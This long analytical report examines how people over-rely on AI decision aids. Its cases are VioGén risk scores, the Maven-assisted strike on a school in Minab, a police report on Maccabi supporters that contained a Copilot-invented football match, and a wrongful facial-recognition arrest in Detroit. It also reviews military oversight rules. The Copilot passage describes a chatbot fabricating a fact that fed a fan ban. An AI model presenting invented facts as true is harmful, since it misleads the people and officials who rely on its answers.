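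Some women were killed after the police accepted their VioGén scores. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her at their home near Madrid. An officer took her through the questionnaire, VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. According to government figures in the *Times* article, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after VioGén assessed them. The reporters examined a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women as low or negligible risk.

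About 56 per cent of the killings in the review involved women with lower risk ratings, but about 83 per cent of all active cases had those ratings. Women with higher ratings made up about 17 per cent of active cases and 44 per cent of the killings, so their risk was roughly four times as high. The comparison is rough because the killings and the active cases come from different years, and because police give women with high scores more protection, which probably prevented some deaths. The scores do seem to help identify women at greater risk, but they still place many women in danger in the low-risk group, where officers have the least reason to look again.

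Spain has changed the formula more than once. In 2019 the Interior Ministry added a separate calculation for the risk of homicide, because the signs that a man will kill differ somewhat from the signs that he will hit his partner again. In January 2025 it introduced VioGén 2, which abolished the lowest rating, "negligible". A woman who might have received that rating now gets at least the protection that goes with a low rating. Abolishing the rating is probably more dependable than asking officers to spot the exceptions, although it takes up police time and doesn't help a woman whose true risk is high.

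### Plans in seconds, minutes for each target

The US Air Force has run a series of trials, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to measure how quickly people and software can plan together. Military staff solve simulated battle problems, such as choosing which aircraft to send against a threat, with and without software from several companies.

The Air Force reported that in the second trial, in 2025, software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reading all of one company's solutions in another hour would have less than 0.6 seconds for each, so in practice the software also has to choose which few to show. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude said of the trials that software had produced more plans in seconds than people did in about 15 minutes, but that not all of its plans would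 have worked.

The 505th Command and Control Wing, an Air Force unit, reported better results from the third trial, which included Canadian and British personnel. Recommendations were up to 90 per cent faster with software; people without it took about 19 minutes. Experts judged 97 per cent of the best program's plans to be workable and tactically valid, while 48 per cent of the plans people made without software met the same standard.

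These figures come from the service that wants the tools, and they compare the best of several programs with people in general. They also measure whether a plan would work, not whether the attack would be lawful. If the 97 per cent figure is right, a reviewer will find it harder to improve accuracy. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good plans would have to catch about 65 per cent of the bad ones to avoid lowering it. Spotting a flaw may be easier than writing a plan, but the trial's headline figures don't show how many flaws people spotted.

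The pace of targeting limits how much time people have for review. If a headquarters received 1,000 proposed targets in a day, about as many as American forces reported striking on the first day of the Iran campaign, 20 reviewers working 12 hours each would have 14.4 minutes per target, with no time for meals or handovers. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 7.2 minutes. That is still far longer than the 20 seconds that Abraham's sources described for Lavender. But if a proper check of the images, the no-strike list and recent reports takes one reviewer an hour, the team could do it for only 240 of the 1,000 targets.

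The headquarters could divide the time unequally. If 800 of the targets are plainly military, such as radar sites in open desert, and get five minutes each, the other 200 can have 52 minutes each. But someone must first decide which targets are plainly military, and an out-of-date record that lists a school as a barracks could put the school in the five-minute group.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

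The most obvious remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for abnormalities in animal X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore seems to raise both d and f, which is useful with mediocre software but possibly harmful with excellent software.

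Holbrook and colleagues also had people answer before seeing the robot's advice, and most still deferred to the robot. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether answering first helped. They point to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which making people think before they took the AI's advice reduced their reliance on it when it was wrong. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so staff under pressure might well look for a way around them.

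Judging first also depends on the reviewer's judgement being independent of the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified items with help from a biased AI and kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has used one tool for years may therefore make the same errors as the tool, even when judging first. A force could guard against this by having analysts do some cases entirely without the tool.

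The evidence for explanations is weak, although they are popular with designers. Explanations made no difference to the Dutch officers' trust. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), retired police officers and members of the public used a predictive policing tool that gave explanations in text, pictures or both. The retired officers trusted the tool more when it gave both, but their decisions did not improve. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The methods that worked best made people check the output for themselves.

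The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues seems to contradict this, because it found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. But the analysis compared teams with people working alone. If an explanation persuades people to follow good software, their results will improve, even if it would persuade them just as well when the software is wrong. A reviewer needs an explanation that makes errors easier to see, for example by showing the date of the image and the original report.

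Training has somewhat better support, particularly when trainees see the software fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated control system. Those who had seen faulty advice during training checked later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The cadets' results are also consistent with training helping, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to it. A short introduction might even backfire, since Horowitz and Kahn found the most switching among people who knew a moderate amount about AI.

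Supervisors can also test reviewers during daily work by adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the stream of cases and recording how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared in half of the images, but 30 per cent of targets that appeared in one image in a hundred. Someone who reviews accurate software has the same difficulty, because its errors are rare.

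Seeding also gives a force an estimate of d, which it otherwise lacks. With 20 seeded errors, a reviewer who catches half of all errors will find about 10 and one who catches a tenth will find about two, so even a small test is enough to distinguish them. The airport evidence may not apply to targeting or police alerts, where a check involves more than looking at a picture. Somebody could also act on a planted error, so replaying old cases with known answers would be safer than planting a false target in a live system. Forces could try this before any law requires it.

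Another approach is to divide the task so that the person doesn't repeat the software's work. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with the better partner. The experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test. In targeting, for example, software could search the images for vehicles while an analyst finds out who lives in the building next to them.

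## Three errors followed from record to outcome

Experiments measure how often one person misses one error. In a real organisation, a mistake has to get past several people, who may work in different offices, years apart. Journalists, inspectors and lawyers have uncovered enough about three mistakes to trace each from the original record to its consequences. The mistakes contributed to an American missile strike on an Iranian school, a ban on Israeli football supporters in Birmingham and the arrest of an innocent man in Detroit.

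### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by mid-October, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed officials. Some spoke to CNN and others to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

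The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. More walls built in 2022 separated a medical clinic from the buildings around it.

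One analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main US military intelligence database, which informs targeting. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a lawful target after that. Kaine (2026) also asked how an analyst can formally report such a concern and what then happens to the target.

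According to a New York Times report mentioned in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, targeting staff relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is a little puzzling, since commercial satellites had photographed the painted walls and the pitch by 2018. Either the military's images were older than that, or they showed the changes and nobody recognised a school. Newer images would solve the first problem, but the second requires a person or program to compare old and new images and work out what the changes mean.

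US Central Command, which ran the campaign, then worked out the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to two sources in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

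Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI. The personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If they took the absence of a warning to mean that the entry was sound, this was automation bias.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was responsible neither for the data in Maven nor for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. Palantir also had employees at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running, so someone there presumably knew what Maven did and didn't check. After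 the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Personnel had apparently been relying on Maven to do something like this before the function existed. One person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

CNN's sources describe a different failure. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Harici, a Turkish news site relaying CNN's reporting, adds that the warnings were automatic and that a target needed a senior officer's approval to join the strike list. If this is right, people overrode correct warnings from the software, which is the opposite of automation bias.

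Both accounts could be true, because commanders may have dismissed warnings in one database while staff who worked in Maven saw none. It would help to know how many other targets carried the same warning. Somebody could have checked a few in an afternoon, but if there were hundreds, commanders had to choose between a long delay and a large risk. They could not tell from the warning which entries were like the school's and which were old but still accurate.

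Earlier reports had largely cleared AI. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who had compiled the target lists over the years. He argued that software would probably have done better, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Both articles appeared within three weeks of the strike, long before details of the Pentagon inquiry leaked. Software probably did not mistake the school for a barracks, and the articles are fairly convincing on that point, but reliance on Maven matters more in explaining why nobody caught the old label.

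#### The reviews before the strike

Several people were supposed to look at each target. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all had a role. Albergotti's sources described another review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike to confirm that each target is legitimate. If reviewers notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare images of the site over time. Nobody outside the process seems to know whether anyone requested this for Minab. Either way, the arrangement has a weakness, because software that is good at spotting small changes is used only after a person notices something odd.

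The lawyers could not have made up for this. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard's navy can correctly conclude that it is a military objective without checking whether the record is right. A launch crew that checks the coordinates does not check who uses the building either.

The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams have the job of mapping the civilian buildings near a target, assessing who is likely to be there and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration built up this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Hegseth dismantled most of it. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the cuts removed about 90 per cent of the staff across several teams, leaving fewer than 20, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

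No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. It's unclear whether one would have saved the school, because a team using the same database might have believed the same label, but mapping the area is one of the few steps in which someone asks what is actually there.

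Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first blow left less time for finalising targets. They described the result as an accumulation of small failures, with several missed chances to stop it.

#### Counting the dead and investigating the strike

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The most careful is probably by Airwars, which documents civilian casualties. Its researchers spent months checking identities and named 157 people, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026). Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and one teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more in the second week of March.

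Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. In late March the UN human rights chief gave 168 as the total for pupils and adults (OHCHR, 2026), so state media may have mistaken the total for the number of children. The lower counts came later and are based on more detailed work.

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike. The military normally assesses an attack in three phases. Analysts took less than a week to finish the first two, which establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this third phase for Minab. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

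One American official told Cohen that the strike so clearly needed a thorough investigation by someone outside Central Command that this investigation replaced the third phase. The investigators submitted their findings in April, and the official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed more study. That may be so, but other sources said that Central Command had shared what the investigators learned with only a handful of people. American forces were still bombing Iran, so officers elsewhere who were choosing targets from the same records could have used that information.

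In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that the failure went beyond negligence. According to the Hindustan Times, the mission classed the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack and reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. Its report is not binding. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

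The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that the report would not come out until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the work had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon's official position was that the investigation continued. A clause in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, so the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon called the investigation unfinished.

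### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any Maccabi supporters. The local safety advisory group, in which the council and the emergency services consider the risks of large events, had barred them on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force rated the match "high risk" and supported the rating with a written report to the group. The report mentioned an earlier match in Britain between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

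In this case there was no record at all. Someone at the force used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, to search for information, and the answer included the invented match. An officer or analyst then treated the match as intelligence and it went into the report, where it looked like every other statement about the club's past matches.

The force was supposed to validate intelligence before relying on it. In a statement to the Commons published by Westminster Brief, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, had called the force's validation a cause for "significant concern" and its record keeping "poor". It is therefore hard to tell who, if anyone, checked the West Ham claim. Anyone who looked up either club's past results would have seen within a minute or two that it was false. The advisory group provided little further check,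 because its other members depended on the police for this kind of information.

Outsiders exposed the problem. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee doesn't normally examine a single force's operational decisions, but it opened a short inquiry, partly because it was worried about what the police had told it. In their reply of 21 November, the police had left out the full risk assessment they gave the advisory group. They had also relied on claims about violence around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam that the Dutch police disputed.

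Mahmood asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, for a rapid review on 27 November. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) gave her the first conclusions on 14 January, ten weeks after the match and too late to help any supporter who had wanted to attend.

Chief Constable Craig Guildford had told MPs that the West Ham error came from a Google search and that the force had not used AI. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* reports that he had also told the inspectors that the force did not use AI tools for the report, but that another interviewee said the match came from a Copilot search and called it an "AI hallucination". On the day of the inspectorate's letter, Guildford apologised to the MPs and told them that the source was Copilot, according to Al-Monitor (2026). He wrote that he had only just found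 this out. If so, he could not have made staff check the chatbot's answers.

The inspectorate found eight inaccuracies, including the invented match. The others seem to have been ordinary exaggeration. For example, the force had overstated the number of Dutch police on duty in Amsterdam, and Mahmood said the exaggerated or untrue claims included those about attacks on officers and taxi drivers. Cooke also found that the force had understated the danger to Israeli supporters if they travelled. He saw signs of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits a conclusion already reached.

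The force would therefore probably have given the same advice without Copilot. In looking for reasons to ban the supporters, it had already gathered several bad ones from human sources, and the chatbot added another. But the invented match was probably the easiest of the eight errors to disprove, because whether a match took place is a simple question of fact. It may have done more to discredit the police report than to persuade the advisory group.

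Mahmood said that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he stepped down. The force apologised, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct will examine any misconduct by senior officers, according to Hello Rayo's *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report*. The harm was smaller than at Minab, and the official response was faster.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A security camera recorded him, but the picture was poor and he never looked straight at the lens. In March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police used facial recognition software to compare a still from the video with about 49 million photographs, many of them from driving licences.

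In a collection that size, even very good software will find people who just look similar to the thief. If it wrongly matched one photograph in a million, it would return 49 wrong faces. The thief's own picture might not be in the collection. The software returned a ranked list, and the examiner picked out an old licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb. According to the ACLU, which later represented him, he ranked ninth.

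The examiner's report to the Detroit police carried a warning in capital letters that it was an investigative lead, not a positive identification, and was not probable cause for an arrest. The police therefore needed other evidence. Without asking where Williams was on the day of the theft, a detective put his photograph in a set of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She chose Williams, but she had not witnessed the theft and had seen the thief only in the same video.

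The software had chosen Williams because his face resembled the one in the video, so a person comparing six faces with that video was likely to choose him too. The woman who made the comparison confirmed the resemblance, but her choice added almost nothing to the evidence that he was the thief. A magistrate nevertheless approved a warrant.

In September 2019 Detroit's police commissioners restricted facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions. The new rule would have prevented the search for the watch thief, but nobody reviewed the leads from earlier searches. On 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

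The error emerged when a detective showed Williams the still. He held it next to his face and said it wasn't him. By his account, one of the detectives remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Even so, they released him only on bail, and prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later. After the New York Times reported the arrest that June, the county prosecutor apologised. Around the same time, the police chief, James Craig, said that if officers relied on the software alone, it would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time. That was a rough estimate, but it implies a precision of about 4 per cent, and a detective who believed it would probably not have asked for a warrant on this evidence.

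Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and accepted new rules. Detroit officers may no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition result alone, or on a result followed only by a photo line-up. They must have independent evidence before they put a person matched by the software in a line-up. The police also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit the cases since 2017 in which they had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

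In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a facial recognition match and a photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. The city's 2019 restriction allowed the search because carjacking is a violent crime. It limited when detectives could use the software but did little about how they confirmed a match, so the city had reason to go further.

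#### A similar arrest in New York

New York police made a similar mistake in April 2025, when they arrested Trevis Williams. A woman had reported that a delivery worker exposed himself to her in a Manhattan building. According to the New York Times, which reported the case that August, facial recognition returned several possible matches from a blurry camera image, a detective put Trevis Williams's photograph in a line-up, and the woman identified him.

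The victim had seen the offender, unlike the contractor in Detroit. But she had described a man of about 5 feet 6 inches and 160 pounds, while Trevis Williams was 6 feet 2 inches and 230 pounds. The police already had her description, and it should have stopped them. His phone's location data also put him miles away. The police held him for more than two days, and prosecutors dropped the case in July. New York's software came with the same kind of warning as Michigan's, that a match is not enough for an arrest, and the line-up again seemed to provide the further evidence needed.

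### How much the software contributed

| | Check on paper | Why it failed | What the software contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Reviews by analysts, lawyers and commanders, and warnings about old data | Reviewers worked from an outdated label, and commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings | Speed, and perhaps false reassurance |
| West Midlands | Validation of intelligence | Nobody seems to have checked the club's past matches | One invented match among eight inaccuracies |
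| Detroit | Confirmation of a match by other evidence | The line-up relied on the same video as the search | The suspect's name |

A rough way to judge how much the software contributed is to ask what would probably have happened without it. Robert Williams would almost certainly not have come to the detective's attention, since nothing else connected him to the theft. The software contributed most in his case, even though police also made an ordinary error by treating a line-up as confirmation. In Birmingham, the supporters would probably have stayed away even without the software.

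Minab is the hardest to judge. The wrong label was years older than the war, and American forces had made a similar mistake in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after using out-of-date maps and databases to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. A slower staff could easily have attacked the school too, but it might have prepared fewer targets for the first day, and each extra hour would have given somebody a chance to check a recent picture. On the evidence so far, human record keeping seems to have caused the error, and Maven seems to have contributed to the failure to catch it. The unpublished report could change this assessment, especially if it shows what Maven displayed for the site and whether any warning reached its users.

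Adding more reviewers of the same kind would have done little in any of these cases, because the lawyer at Central Command, the advisory group in Birmingham and the contractor in Detroit all started from material that already contained the error or had produced it. Evidence from other sources, none of it secret or expensive, would have helped, such as a current satellite image, a list of old football results or information about where Williams had been that day.

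The three cases can't show how often such errors happen, because many others would not come to light as these did. Journalists could identify the school and its pupils, MPs could demand documents, and Williams could hold the photograph beside his own face. After an air strike on a wrongly labelled house in a remote area, there may be nobody who can prove what the house was. A driver whom the police stop and release may never learn that software prompted the stop.

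## Who oversees military decision aids

Before a force uses a targeting aid, its lawyers may review it and its officials may check that it complies with policy. Legislators can ask questions or withhold money, and suppliers can write limits into their contracts. States developed most of this oversight for weapons, so it applies rather unevenly to software that only gives advice.

| Layer | Does it reach software that only advises? | Is it binding? |
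|---|---|---|
| Legal weapons review | Disputed | Yes, for parties to Additional Protocol I |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Mainly when the software is part of a weapon system | Yes, within the Pentagon |
| US responsible-AI tenets | Yes | No |
| British and NATO AI policies | Yes | The British directive binds defence staff; NATO relies on its members |
| Congress or parliament | Yes, if it can get the information | It can pass laws and control money |
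| A supplier's contract | Yes, if the two sides agree | Yes, between the two sides |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Mostly no | Undecided |

### Legal weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its own weapons since the 1970s.

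Lawyers disagree about whether a decision aid counts as a means or method of warfare, which a state must review. On a narrow reading, a ranked list of buildings is not a means of warfare because, like a map, it doesn't injure anyone. On a broader reading, a force that picks its targets from such a list has adopted a new method of warfare and must review it. Few states publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell how many have examined a system like Maven.

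Even the broader reading of Article 36 might achieve little, because reviewers traditionally ask whether a force can use a weapon lawfully. Almost any decision aid would pass that test, since a careful analyst with enough time could check everything it suggests. A more useful review would ask whether analysts will have that time. Human Rights Watch reports that British forces tested a prototype targeting system called Asgard in Estonia in 2025 and presented it as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Article 36 covers development as well as adoption, so on the broader reading British lawyers should already be asking which checks analysts can complete in that time.

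Software also changes after the review. A supplier may replace the model behind a tool in an afternoon, and the data change every day. Human Rights Watch adds that simulations and trials give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail, so the lawyers may not have enough information even during the review. Reviewers who examined Maven thoroughly before the Iran war might have found that it did not warn users about old intelligence, but they would have missed the out-of-date entry for the school because they examine the tool, not each record in it.

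### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

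The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes systems that aren't weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets that an operator has selected. The definition includes a weapon's own software for finding possible targets, showing them to the operator and ranking them. The directive therefore covers an air-defence battery's software for ranking incoming aircraft. It probably doesn't cover Maven when Maven ranks buildings for a missile crew hundreds of miles away, although Maven's ranking may affect far more civilians. Maven's direct link to the system that controls the Army's guns makes the boundary harder to draw.

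Classifying Maven as part of a semi-autonomous weapon would bring it under the general rules on design and testing, but such weapons don't normally need approval by senior officials. The directive also doesn't define "appropriate", as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. American officials have defended this flexibility by arguing that a missile-defence crew and a planner with a week to decide need different amounts of judgement. That argument is reasonable, but without a definition an inspector has no minimum level of judgement to enforce.

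### The responsible-AI tenets and the GAO review

The Pentagon's policy on responsible AI covers software that only advises, because its tenets apply whether or not the software is part of a weapon. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, set out the six tenets in a memo in May 2021. They deal with governance, users' trust in the tools, how the department develops and buys AI, the requirements it sets, cooperation with allies and others, and the skills of its workforce.

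The tenets' weakness is that a project can fall short of them without breaking a rule, although officials understand that they should follow them. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the tenets for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told NPR that the document is a memo and "not a department instruction".

GAO published the review on 14 October 2026. It originated in a Senate report on the 2025 defence bill, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each about one project. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. The NPR article, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, gives the main answers:

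- Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.
- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

Requirements matter because testers check a system against them. If a contract requires software to detect 90 per cent of enemy vehicles but sets no limit on false alarms, a tool that also flags hundreds of school buses can pass. Tools also need monitoring after delivery, because one that works in the desert may fail in snow, as Maven's image recognition did. Without monitoring, the failure may go unnoticed until it leads to a bad strike.

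### What ten projects can show

The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development, and GAO looked at ten. If the auditors had picked those ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent, or roughly 40 to 220 of 300 projects.

ExecutiveGov describes the ten as selected, so even that wide range may be too narrow. GAO often chooses examples for their variety. For a separate report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), it chose 13 purchases to cover different agencies, technologies and kinds of contract, and called the sample "nongeneralizable". The ten answers probably can't be generalized either.

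Still, a small sample can show that a problem exists. If only 5 per cent of projects had requirements inconsistent with the tenets, a random sample of ten would include four or more of them about once in a thousand tries. Unless GAO went looking for bad cases, the problem is unlikely to be very rare. Officials also have some reason to present their projects favourably, which makes the four admissions more credible. But Czyz said some projects were at an early stage, so an official who didn't know about monitoring may not have reached that decision yet.

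In February 2026, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the department apply its responsible AI tenets, had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while their office was being restructured. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

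The division also runs a working council where different parts of the Pentagon can compare problems. It didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because the staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had problems that more collaboration could have eased. GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports.

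Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI and militarily effective AI should be the same thing, since testing shows users what a system can and can't do. Hegseth, however, said in a speech in January that for national security, the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". His argument is strongest where soldiers would die because a tool arrived late, and a tool fielded early would make only harmless mistakes. It is much weaker for a targeting aid, where some of the harm from mistakes falls on civilians. Three people would also struggle to advise more than 300 projects, however fast or slowly the military moves.

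### British and NATO policy

British Ministry of Defence policy covers decision aids more directly. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published in 2022, sets principles for all military AI, including that people must remain responsible for it and understand it well enough for their role. A directive of November 2024, JSP 936, turns the principles into duties for defence staff, such as assessing a project's ethical risks and naming the people responsible for it. Because this is internal policy, a minister can change it without a vote in Parliament, and a civilian harmed by a strike can't sue under it.

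Parliament has concentrated on weapons. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. The committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Committees can also question ministers about the digital targeting web, but the most useful evidence, such as test results and legal reviews, usually stays secret.

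NATO adopted six principles for responsible AI in 2021, including lawfulness, accountability and traceability, and later set up a review board to help put them into practice. The principles apply to decision aids as well as weapons, but the alliance depends on its members to follow them. NATO is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so when its headquarters staff use NATO's version of Maven, each member must decide whether its own legal review has to cover a system the alliance bought.

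### Congress

Congress can demand documents, hold hearings, write laws and withhold funding. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of House members, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous targeting, and raises the question of whether existing law can deal with them.

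The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on human review support that warning, at least for reviewers who have little time and no independent evidence. All five witnesses on the commission's list came from outside government: two from human-rights organisations, two from research or policy institutes and one from a university. The hearing put their criticism on the public record, but members had no chance to question an official who had run Maven. The commission also can't send a bill to the House floor.

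Five days later three senior Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They asked for inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, to investigate the Minab strike and the chatbot error that nearly led Americans to board a Chinese ship. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that the senators also wanted the investigators to have unrestricted access and more of their findings to be disclosed. Such an investigation could produce better evidence than a hearing because an inspector general can examine classified logs. But the senators were in the minority in September, so they could request an investigation but not require one.

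#### The defence bill for 2027

The most important proposal is in the Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. According to the Arms Control Association, it would write the existing requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would keep records of the data and logic used to select targets, as well as a store of reports on failures and near misses.

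A law of this kind would be harder for a defence secretary to drop than a memo or a directive. The record of target selection would be particularly useful for overseeing decision aids. After a strike like the one on Minab, investigators could see how old the intelligence was, what the software displayed and whether anyone dismissed a warning. If the final text applies the duty only to weapons, it could leave Maven out again.

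The bill would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) think the steps under way in Congress still leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

Several Democrats had also proposed bills. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a new review when an AI capability changes significantly, such as through a software update, and would protect staff who report misuse. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The House version of the defence bill includes a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities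 across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Both chambers want some form of incident reporting, so it seems the part most likely to remain in the final bill.

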